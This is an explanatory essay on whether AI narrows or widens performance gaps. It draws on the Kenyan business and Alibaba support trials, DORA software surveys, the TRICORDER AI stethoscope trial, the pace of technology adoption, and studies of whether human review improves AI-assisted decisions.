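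The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory, and it doesn't establish why the weak owners chose badly. The trial could randomise only access to AI, not judgment, so owners of stronger businesses may also have had more cash or a better location. An owner with excellent judgment but little cash might have picked a discount over backup power because only backup power costs money up front.

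### Levelling and amplifying

Otis and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and earlier ones to the kind of task. Earlier studies mostly gave people narrow tasks, where the AI's output was either mostly useful or mostly harmful. The Kenyan owners had to pick a few good ideas out of a large, mixed set. More generally, AI narrows the gap between strong and weak performers when people can use its output as given, and widens it when they have to choose, adapt or judge that output.

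Suppose two agents answer customers, and we score their replies out of 10. The weak agent's replies score 4, the strong agent's 8 and the AI's 7. If both agents send whatever the AI suggests, the weak one gains 3 points, the strong one loses 1 and the gap disappears. If only the weak agent does this, the gap still shrinks from 4 points to 1. The weak agent needs no particular ability to benefit, because accepting the AI's suggestions is enough.

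Now suppose the AI offers a business owner five suggestions, of which two would raise profit by 10% and three would lower it by 10%. An owner who can tell them apart picks a good one and gains 10%. An owner who picks one at random has a 40% chance of gaining 10% and a 60% chance of losing 10%, for an average loss of 2%. The same suggestions therefore create an average gap of 12 percentage points between the two owners.

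In this second example, the owner's judgment limits the result only because most of the suggestions are bad. If a better model offered four good suggestions out of five, an owner who picked at random would gain 6% on average and the gap would shrink to 4 points. The Kenyan result may therefore apply less to today's models, which are much stronger than GPT-4, released in March 2023. A stronger model would not solve the whole problem, because the Kenyan assistant had only the information that owners typed, and the average question was about 14 words long. That is too little to determine whether a food stall can afford to cut its prices, although a better model might request the missing details.

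Support agents had to use some judgment too, since they followed only 38% of the suggestions. But the supplier had already done much of the choosing for them by training the assistant to favour replies that had worked before. The assistant also offered nothing when it had too little data about a situation. A poor reply spoils only one chat, while a shopkeeper may need weeks to find out that a discount has failed. Both tools ran on GPT models, so the way people had set up the work around them largely explains why the support assistant narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers while the shopkeepers' tool widened it.

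### A test at Alibaba

If this explanation is right, a tool that writes ready-to-send messages should help weak workers most. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such a tool. In early 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 customer service agents on its shopping site Taobao, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, and agents could send its messages with one click.

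Customers rated chats from one to five. Over four weeks, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points for the weakest fifth of agents, 0.19 for the next fifth and 0.08 for the middle fifth. It made no clear difference for the second-strongest fifth and lowered ratings by 0.28 for the strongest.

The effects are in the order that the explanation predicts, but their size is doubtful. The agents with the worst ratings in any month include some who were unlucky, and their ratings would have recovered anyway. Comparing them with equally low-rated agents who had no assistant should remove this effect. But the average rating of the weakest agents with the assistant rose by 0.80 points, almost exactly the 0.81 that the study attributes to AI. That would mean similar agents without the assistant hardly recovered at all, which is hard to believe. Some of the 0.81 may therefore be unlucky agents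 returning to their usual ratings, and some of the fall at the top could be lucky agents doing the same.

How agents used the assistant is better evidence for the explanation. The weakest agents used its suggestions in 40% of the chats where its diagnosis matched the one they recorded at the end, and in 37% of the chats where it didn't. So they screened the suggestions very little, and they still gained the most. In Kenya, by contrast, whether people gained at all seems to have depended on what they picked.

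The example above explains the decline among the strongest agents less well. In it, a strong agent gets worse by sending replies that are worse than the agent's own. But the strongest agents at Alibaba used the assistant in only 18% of their chats, against 39% for the weakest, and Ni and colleagues found no sign that they got worse suggestions. They think the tool disrupted the way these agents worked. Agents at Alibaba handle two or three chats at a time. When the strongest ones used the assistant, they appear to have spent longer away in other chats, replied more slowly later in the conversation and had more customers come back within ten minutes. The evidence for the extra time away is fairly weak, but if this account is right, a good tool can make skilled people perform worse even when none of its advice is bad.

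The assistant also did not reduce the share of customers who returned with the same problem within three days, which was 38% before the trial. Alibaba's rules on what agents may offer stayed the same, so a better-written message could not get a customer a refund they excluded. Neither the agent's skill nor the tool was the limiting factor for that outcome.

Alibaba's trial tests only the levelling half of the explanation. The evidence for the amplifying half still comes mainly from the Kenyan trial. A direct test would give weak owners the same assistant and a human coach to help them choose. If their losses turned into gains, that would indicate that they had lacked judgment; if not, they more likely lacked money. David Holtz, one of the researchers behind the Kenyan trial, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that coaches can help fill the gap.

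### Gaps between organisations

If the thesis is right, AI should also widen the gap between well-run and badly run organisations. The main evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google research programme on how companies build and release software. In 2025 it surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and collected more than 100 hours of interviews and other qualitative material. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AI is an amplifier, which "magnifies the strengths of high-performing organizations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones".

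InfoQ's *AI Is Amplifying Software Engineering Performance, Says the 2025 DORA Report* explains that AI lets programmers write more code, faster. A company with clear procedures, good documentation and careful code review can turn the extra code into better software. In a disorganised company, the extra code makes review harder and fragile systems less stable. The Kenyan result is similar, except that it depended on the owner's judgment rather than an organisation's procedures.

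The measured effects are modest. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget they were "not a huge improvement" but "decidedly an improvement". *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI helped teams deliver more software but often made it less stable.

A survey like this can show that strong organisations report better results with AI, but not that AI caused the difference. Suppose AI has no effect, but well-run companies give it first to their best teams as a reward, while struggling companies push it on the teams that are furthest behind. Heavy users of AI would then outperform light users in the well-run companies and underperform them in the struggling ones, so the survey would seem to show AI amplifying existing strengths and weaknesses.

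DORA's way of measuring AI use makes cause and effect harder to separate. DORA's *Survey Questions*, from a companion guide to the 2025 report, lists three questions that together measure adoption: how much people have relied on AI at work, how much they trusted the quality of its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a task. A team with good documentation probably gets better answers from AI and so trusts it more, which makes it count as a heavier adopter. In that case, being well run causes both the higher adoption score and the good results.

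To establish causation, researchers would have to give AI to a randomly chosen half of a large group of companies. An easier substitute would be to give every team the tool eventually, but in random order.

Records of what teams did are somewhat better evidence than surveys. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* uses two years of these records from more than 4,000 teams. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, agrees with DORA that AI amplifies existing conditions. But DORA holds that strong foundations give some protection, whereas Faros AI found no evidence that organisations with strong engineering before AI avoided the loss of quality that came with heavy use. Faros AI's teams also chose how much AI to use, so its figures don't establish cause either. Still, if strong and weak organisations both lose quality, good engineering practice protects less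 than the claim that AI amplifies existing conditions implies.

DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarises DORA's 2026 guide to calculating the return on investment in AI for software development. According to the summary, productivity dips for the first one to three months after a company adopts AI and then climbs. If so, a one-off survey has another weakness, because a well-run team that started using AI a month ago could look like a team that AI is harming.

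AI could also narrow the gaps between workers at one company while widening the gap between that company and its rivals. A firm with excellent support agents and years of recorded chats can train an assistant that brings its weakest agents closer to its best. A competitor whose agents are all mediocre has much less good work to train an assistant on. Whether this is happening is unknown, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on only one company and its contractors.

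## Why do capable AI tools sometimes change little in an institution?

An AI tool can do well in tests, get a regulator's approval and still change almost nothing, because the people who have it hardly use it. This seems to be much of what happened in TRICORDER, a large trial of an AI stethoscope among British family doctors.

The AI stethoscope is about the size of a playing card. A doctor holds it against the patient's chest for 15 seconds while it records the heart's sounds and electrical signals. Three algorithms then flag signs of a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm (atrial fibrillation), or valve disease. The main aim was to find more cases of heart failure, in which the heart doesn't pump blood around the body properly. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, more than 70% of British patients with heart failure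 learn they have it only after an emergency trip to hospital.

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 96 general practices to receive an AI-enabled stethoscope and training in how to use it, and 109 to carry on as usual. Over 12 months, the practices with the device diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the data are compatible with anything from a 14% fall to a 2% rise. *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* (Hinze) reports that the practices with the device also didn't find significantly more atrial fibrillation or valve disease.

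The 96 practices had 701,933 registered patients and made 12,725 examinations with the device, or one for every 55 patients. Some patients may have had more than one, so at most 1.8% were examined. The 972 clinicians who used the device averaged 13 examinations each, about one a month.

The figure of 0.94 comes from an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone in the practices that got the device with everyone in the practices that didn't, whether or not a doctor ever used it on them. Because chance decided which practices got the device, the two groups should be alike on average, and a clear difference between them would be good evidence that handing out the device caused it. But if there is no clear difference, the analysis can't show whether the device doesn't help or doctors didn't use it. That may not matter to a health service deciding whether to buy the stethoscopes, since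 it would get no extra diagnoses in either case.

### Patients whom doctors chose to examine

The researchers also compared patients examined with the device to similar patients at the other practices. The examined patients were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure, 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease. Medcalf takes this as a sign that the device performed well and that low use limited its effect (*AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Imperial College London's account of its own trial).

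But under the TRICORDER protocol, clinicians used the device "at their own discretion", and a doctor is more likely to use a stethoscope when something seems wrong with the patient's heart. Suppose 4 in 100 of the patients examined with the device have undiagnosed heart failure, compared with 2 in 100 of the other patients. If doctors order the right blood tests, the examined group will have twice the rate of diagnoses even if the device contributes nothing.

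The researchers tried to correct for this by matching each examined patient with a similar one. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that the matched patients had seen a doctor at least once but might not have had any stethoscope examination. The researchers could also link only about half of the examined patients to their records. A commenter on the post quotes the paper as saying that examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease. Matching can adjust for differences like these because they are in the records, but a doctor's hunch may not be recorded.

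A rough calculation gives another reason to doubt the figure of 2.33. If the examined patients had only an average risk of heart failure, they would account for about 1.8% of diagnoses, and multiplying their rate by 2.33 would raise the total by about 2.4%, slightly above the top of the trial's confidence interval. But the device was meant for people with breathlessness, fatigue or swollen legs, whose risk is well above average. If their risk were five times the average, they would account for about 9% of diagnoses and the total would rise by about 12%, which would very probably have shown up in the trial. So low use doesn't fully explain the result, and the device's true benefit to the patients examined was probably well below 2.33. The confidence interval for that figure allows this, since it starts at 1.28.

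Hinze describes a second study that provides some better evidence that AI can detect what doctors miss. In it, 357 patients aged 50 or over were examined with both an ordinary stethoscope and an AI one. Only 13 cases of audible valve disease were found. The AI stethoscope detected 12 of them (92%) and the ordinary one detected 6 (46%), though the AI stethoscope also raised more false alarms. The AI device was operated by trained study coordinators, who didn't have other patients waiting, and several of the researchers were current or former employees of its maker.

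### Extra steps

Use of the stethoscope declined during the TRICORDER trial. Mihir Kelshiker, one of the trial's lead researchers, told Imperial that use fell in some practices because the device "added extra steps to routine care" and did not connect well with the electronic records. Imperial doesn't give a figure for the decline. The British Heart Foundation, which helped fund the trial, reported that 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently after 12 months. That figure combines practices that stopped using it with practices that may never have used it much, so it doesn't measure how far use fell.

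The doctors had practical reasons for this, so it may not be explained by algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Using the device gave them more to do during the appointment and more tests to arrange afterwards. Two-thirds of the people it flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have it after a blood test or scan. The extra work may still be worthwhile, but it takes the doctor's time, while the benefit goes to the patients and to the hospital that avoids an emergency.

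It is also unclear which people were the limiting factor. Doctors decided whether to use the device in each appointment, but not how it would connect to the records. If an engineer had made the device file its results automatically, the same doctors might have kept using it. Hinze quotes Dannii Dougherty of Australia's National Heart Foundation, who suggests building the device into record systems and aiming it at patients at higher risk. The Health Research Authority's *TRICORDER-PLUS* describes the researchers' next study, which evaluates a targeted screening programme.

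### From invention to everyday use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much of AI to spread slowly for reasons like these. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed economies over decades. In their account, researchers first develop a capability, such as a language model, and companies turn it into products. Individuals then learn to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and customs adapt. In slides of the same name for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives each stage its own speed limits. For example, products have to be reliable as well as impressive, and users need time to learn. The stethoscope stalled after the first two stages.

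A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people should not become more sceptical of their view after a breakthrough or more sympathetic to it after a disappointing release. This is consistent, but it means that only evidence about how people use AI can test the view.

They also argue that AI tends to speed up the wrong part of the work. Earlier software already made many routine tasks quick, so the remaining slow parts are often slow for other reasons, such as regulation. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In competitive fields such as law, the gains may also cancel out, since a lawsuit won't end any sooner if AI lets both sides write twice as many documents.

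Narayanan and Kapoor are partly describing what they want to happen. They write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the AI systems, where better technical design can't remove them. A slow institution may therefore be working as they hope, which makes it harder to say whether slowness is a failure.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they criticise people who stop the analysis there. They describe one camp that expects superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and another that treats existing professions and procedures as fixed and wants AI to fit around them. In medicine, for example, the first camp predicts rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and the second answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the second camp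 about the bottleneck, but ask whether drug testing could be faster, for instance by doing some of it in computer simulations.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The best-known precedent is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David used in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) summarises the history. Thomas Edison opened power stations in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. They did not reach half until the 1920s.

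In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a system of shafts and belts that drove all the machines. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric one and kept the shafts and belts. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, known as unit drive. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, and the machines no longer had to stand where a shaft could reach them.

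This took decades because replacing old factories that still worked didn't pay, and because architects and engineers had to work out the new designs for one industry after another. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright trace the surge in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory, but they reject a purely technological explanation. The historian Nicholas Crafts, cited by the IMF (2025), found that the gains from steam were also slow, coming only after 1830, partly because steam-powered industries were at first such a small part of the economy.

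A practice that gives its doctors an AI stethoscope but leaves its appointments and records unchanged is like the factory owner who kept the belts. The comparison is limited because much of the delay in electrification came from buildings that were too good to tear down, which was a matter of capital rather than people's habits or judgment. Many AI tools run on computers that offices already own, so this cause of delay should be weaker now. Old record systems may slow change as old factories did, but replacing software doesn't require a new building.

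A slow start also isn't a sign that a boom is coming, because technologies that never pay off start slowly too. In *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) argues that a new general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, kinds of organisation and regulations, which typically take decades to put in place. He adds that a good outcome isn't guaranteed, because companies can spend years on approaches that turn out to be dead ends.

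### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI has already reached people much faster than electricity or computers did. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% within three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many people can use AI without it changing much about how they work. Most AI users in the survey they discuss used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. They put the resulting gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which assumes that an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more than an hour without it. They also note that a chatbot is much cheaper to try than a computer was to buy.

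*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply posted on LessWrong, objects to comparing AI with personal computers. Smartphones, search engines and social media are more similar to AI, and they spread in years rather than decades. The reply adds that a survey of adults omits AI running inside companies' own software and probably misses the heaviest users. By 2026, some software companies wrote very little of their code by hand.

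The survey is now more than two years old, and working hours increasingly understate how much AI does as agents get better at working alone. Suppose an analyst used to spend 20 hours on a report and now spends one hour instructing an AI agent, which does the rest. Only that hour counts as work with AI, although AI did nearly all of the task.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples can be used as evidence for or against the view that people are the limiting factor. OpenAI's "thinking" models work through a problem at length before answering. People had access to these better models, but almost a year after their release, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the type of model automatically, so users didn't have to learn anything or change their habits. Some of what looks like slow human adaptation is therefore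 a fault in the product, which its maker can fix quickly. Connecting a stethoscope to a patient's records is harder than changing a default setting, but it is also a product problem.

### New organisations

Slow organisations are less of a limit if fast ones can replace them. In the 1920s, a company building its first factory had no shafts left over from steam power, so it could give each machine its own electric motor from the start. A new company can likewise organise its work around AI from its first day.

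In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports hearing from executives at heavy adopters of AI that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive within a year, finishing projects that used to occupy dozens of people for months. These are executives' impressions, not measurements, and they describe the most successful teams. But if even the lower figure is roughly right, a team like this could leave its employer and compete with it, without waiting for its other departments to approve the work.

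This can happen only where customers are free to leave. A software buyer can switch to a three-person supplier, and a reader to a new website. Someone appealing an unemployment benefits decision in Nevada can't take the case to a faster state agency, and no start-up can open a rival court. Change in courts and benefit offices has to come from the institution itself or from the legislature.

A new firm with no old habits would still face the same legal limits and resistance as an old one. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI, and resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

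### Can AI remove the obstacles itself?

A more ambitious reply is that sufficiently capable AI will remove whatever slows it down. This is partly plausible for TRICORDER. A more capable system might listen to the appointment, file the heart recording in the right place and draft the request for a blood test, so that the doctor would only have to hold the device to the patient's chest. The "workflow barriers" of 2024 would then have been a weakness of the tool.

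The same goes for other obstacles that are a matter of work, such as moving data between systems or training staff. Other obstacles are a matter of permission. AI could draft a new rule on who must sign a benefits decision, but a legislature or an agency would still have to adopt it. And a drug trial that must track side effects for five years will take five years unless a regulator accepts other evidence. More capable AI helps with these obstacles only indirectly, by giving the people in charge a stronger reason to change the rules. Officials who see other countries curing diseases faster, for example, may soon change theirs.

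Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2025 that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI began to improve itself, but they thought AI research was nowhere near that point. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were planning regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks with easily checked results, where it has improved rapidly. If they are right, AI will remove obstacles where success is easy to test, such as connecting two record systems, well before it can redesign a hospital.

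### Who has time to read it all?

When AI removes one obstacle, work often piles up at the next. Mollick writes that very productive small teams are causing "tremendous organizational strain" and brutal infighting at their companies as they cut across legal, marketing, engineering and sales. In the same month, a mathematician working with an Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mollick attributes the contrast to AI still being a "single-player technology". Companies have built systems for one person working with one AI or directing many agents, so a firm with 10,000 employees gets 10,000 private accounts and no help coordinating them.

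Adding AI directly to a team does not yet solve this. Mollick describes a study in which Google researchers gave more than 20 teams an AI colleague for five months. The AI did a lot of useful work, but it also took minor problems to senior staff. When someone casually asked about a poster's progress, it posted a link to an unfinished draft that the owner had not wanted anyone to see. These mistakes came mostly from the AI's lack of a sense of who should see what and when, rather than from the quality of its work. People in an office mostly learn this without anyone writing it down.

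If AI speeds up writing but not review, drafts can pile up while output stays the same. Suppose an office has four writers and one expert reviewer, each working 40 hours a week. If a report takes 80 hours to write and 20 to review, the writers can produce two a week and the reviewer can check two. If AI then cuts the writing to half an hour, the total work per report falls from 100 hours to 20.5. But the reviewer can still check only two a week, so the office issues as many reports as before.

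If all five people could both write and review, the office could issue nearly ten reports a week. According to Tate and Yang, however, the people who now generate reports with AI often lack the subject expertise to check them. The office could instead dismiss three of the writers and produce the same two reports a week with two people. That would save a great deal of money, but the people waiting for reports would get no more of them. One senior manager at a multinational told Tate and Yang that the company aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. If AI drafts also contain more errors, and review takes 25 hours instead of 20, output falls to 1.6 reports a week.

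Tate and Yang base their account on an industry panel and on conversations with organisations in New Zealand, so it can't show how common the problem is. The experts they describe are burning out and leaving. Their replacements may be junior staff who trust AI more and approve its work quickly. The review queue would then get shorter, and anyone who measured only speed would conclude that the organisation had adapted to AI. Meanwhile, some firms have stopped hiring the juniors who would normally have become the next expert reviewers.

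## Does human review make AI-assisted decisions more accurate?

Approving AI drafts too quickly makes an organisation's results worse only if careful review improves them. Health authorities generally assume that it does. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before using them. Researchers can test this assumption for decisions with a right answer, such as whether a patient has a heart murmur, by comparing the AI's accuracy with that of the reviewed decisions.

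A reviewer can correct the AI's wrong answers but can also spoil its right ones. Call the AI's accuracy a, the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects c, and the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils o. Before review, a share a of the answers are right and 1 − a are wrong. Review adds (1 − a)c right answers and removes ao, so:

final accuracy = a + (1 − a)c − ao

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones. If the AI is 90% accurate, 1,000 cases contain 100 wrong answers, and the reviewer corrects 40 of them. The reviewer also spoils 27 of the 900 right answers, so accuracy rises to 91.3%. If the AI is 98% accurate, the 1,000 cases contain only 20 wrong answers. The same reviewer corrects 8 of them but spoils about 29 of the 980 right ones, so accuracy falls to 95.9%.

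Review leaves accuracy unchanged when the AI's accuracy, a, equals c/(c + o), where c is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer and o is the chance that they spoil a right one. For this reviewer, that is about 93%. Above that point, they spoil more answers than they correct. To improve on an AI that is 90% accurate, a reviewer has to be more than 9 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and more than 49 times as likely if the AI is 98% accurate. So a reviewer who helped with last year's model may lower accuracy with a better model this year, even if they are just as careful.

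An office that approves every AI decision without reading it keeps the AI's 98% accuracy, so in this example inattentive reviewers do less harm than conscientious ones. But c and o depend on how reviewers behave, which may change with the AI. Reviewers who know that a system is 98% accurate may overrule it less often, which preserves more of its right answers but also lets more of its errors through.

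### Radiologists and endoscopists

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) compares seven medical studies in which clinicians first made a diagnosis alone, then saw the AI's answer, then made a final decision. We can calculate c and o from the reported counts. In one study, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with answers from a simulated AI. In another, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from video clips with a real AI tool.

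| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Doctors with AI | 77% | 80% |
| Wrong AI answers that doctors corrected (c) | 66% | 42% |
| Right AI answers that doctors spoiled (o) | 20% | 5.5% |

The radiologists caught a much larger share of their AI's errors than the endoscopists did, but their review still made the results less accurate than the AI's alone. They also rejected a fifth of the AI's right answers, which outnumbered its wrong ones four to one, so they lost more right answers than they gained. Their break-even point, the AI accuracy above which their review lowers accuracy, was about 77%, just below their AI's accuracy. For the endoscopists it was about 88%, far above their AI's 73%.

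On a yes-or-no question, review improves on the AI's accuracy if, and only if, more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. The radiologists were right in 45% of the cases where they overruled the AI, and the endoscopists in 74%. An office could run the same test by checking only the cases where its reviewers disagreed with the software.

The endoscopists achieved what researchers call human-AI synergy, which means the human and the AI did better together than either did alone. Only three of the seven studies showed it. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and its advice improved their performance but not to the AI's level.

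### Trusting the AI too much or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, lowers c because errors get through. Algorithm aversion raises o because people reject good advice. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, who named algorithm aversion in 2015, found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often refused to rely on it, even after seeing it outperform a human forecaster.

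Reviewers can accept the AI's wrong answers or reject its right ones, and reducing one error can increase the other. If a hospital warns its doctors not to trust the AI, they will probably correct more of its mistakes but also reject more of its right answers. Whether the warning helps depends on how accurate the AI is.

The radiologists in the knee study mostly trusted the AI too little. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched only 16% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, it misled them 9% of the time. The corresponding rates for the endoscopists were 77% and 36%, so they showed far more automation bias but still benefited more from the AI. Automation bias alone doesn't make a reviewer useless, and a very low rate of it may mean that the reviewer is ignoring the AI.

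Automation bias long predates today's AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research from 2004 in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule a computer's wrong advice in 33 to 48% of cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how the same clinician can reject correct suggestions that contradict their first impression and accept wrong ones that agree with it.

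Reviewers can also make mistakes by misjudging how much an AI's prediction adds to their own judgment. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by the economist Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those who could see its predictions did no better on average than those who couldn't. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both were often based on the same evidence.

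Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the scan, and a smudge on the scan raises the probability to 70%. The radiologist and the AI both notice the smudge and say 70%. If they had reached that figure from separate evidence, the two opinions together would justify about 84%. Since both rely on the same smudge, the right answer is still 70%, and a radiologist who moves to 84% has counted the smudge twice. Moehring therefore thinks a slightly weaker AI can sometimes make a better partner, if its makers train it on information the radiologist doesn't have.

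Gérard Cachon, who studies operations at Wharton, expects c to fall as AI improves. A reviewer who checks 20 cases a day will see two errors a day if the AI is 90% accurate, but only one every 50 days if it is 99.9% accurate. The reviewer then has little reason to read every case closely, and giving them one becomes expensive for the employer. The law may also lower c. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who overrule an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who worries about this has a reason to accept the AI's answer even if it is wrong.

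### More than a hundred experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put studies with different kinds of scores on one scale, it used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

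On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The result depended on the kind of task. When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) lists spotting deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients as examples. When the task was to create something, such as a summary or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it came from only 34 results, too few to be confident that the combination beats both partners. The difference between the two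 kinds of task is still unlikely to be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people and AI naturally divide creative work, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most decision tasks, each makes the whole decision and the person then picks between the two answers.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered even more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both people and the AI alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone, the AI was 73% accurate, and participants who saw the AI's answers were 69% accurate. When participants in the same study classified pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but participants were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate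 with the AI.

Since the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, the difference must come from c and o. To get from 73% to 90%, participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors about birds, even if they never changed a right answer to a wrong one. With the hotel reviews, they made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a subject well are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling the AI.

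The comparison with "the better of the two" is somewhat harsh. The researchers could pick the better performer after seeing the scores, but an organisation often doesn't know beforehand whether its staff or its software will do better on a new task. Picking the higher of two measured scores also favours whichever partner was lucky in that test. Neither point explains a gap as large as −0.54, but both make the average loss look bigger than it would to a manager who had to choose in advance.

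### Do newer studies change the result?

These 106 experiments all appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so almost none of them involved the kind of AI that people now use at work. Participants also had little chance to learn how good their AI was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in December 2025) reanalyzed all 74 papers behind the experiments. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with this feedback.

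With feedback, the combination did slightly better than the better partner alone (g = 0.12), and without it, slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers, where there was a gain with feedback (g = 0.30) and a loss without it (g = −0.31). A plausible reason is that an explanation makes an answer more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people learn to discount persuasive answers only after seeing some turn out wrong.

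This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. If the idea is right, many institutions would struggle to benefit from it. A benefits referee may learn of a mistake only when somebody appeals, and a family doctor may never hear what happened to a patient who moved to another practice.

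*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the newest synthesis, covers generative AI such as chatbots and image generators. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People using AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 results included a score for the AI by itself, and in those the combination again did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments shrinks that loss to −0.20. The combination did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models studied are weaker than current ones.

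However, in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o did alone. They improved even on questions that the model couldn't solve by itself, so they can't just have been copying its answers. A conversation may help someone clarify a problem even when the AI's solution is wrong. The formula for review doesn't include this kind of help because it covers only cases where the AI answers first and the person then accepts or changes the answer.

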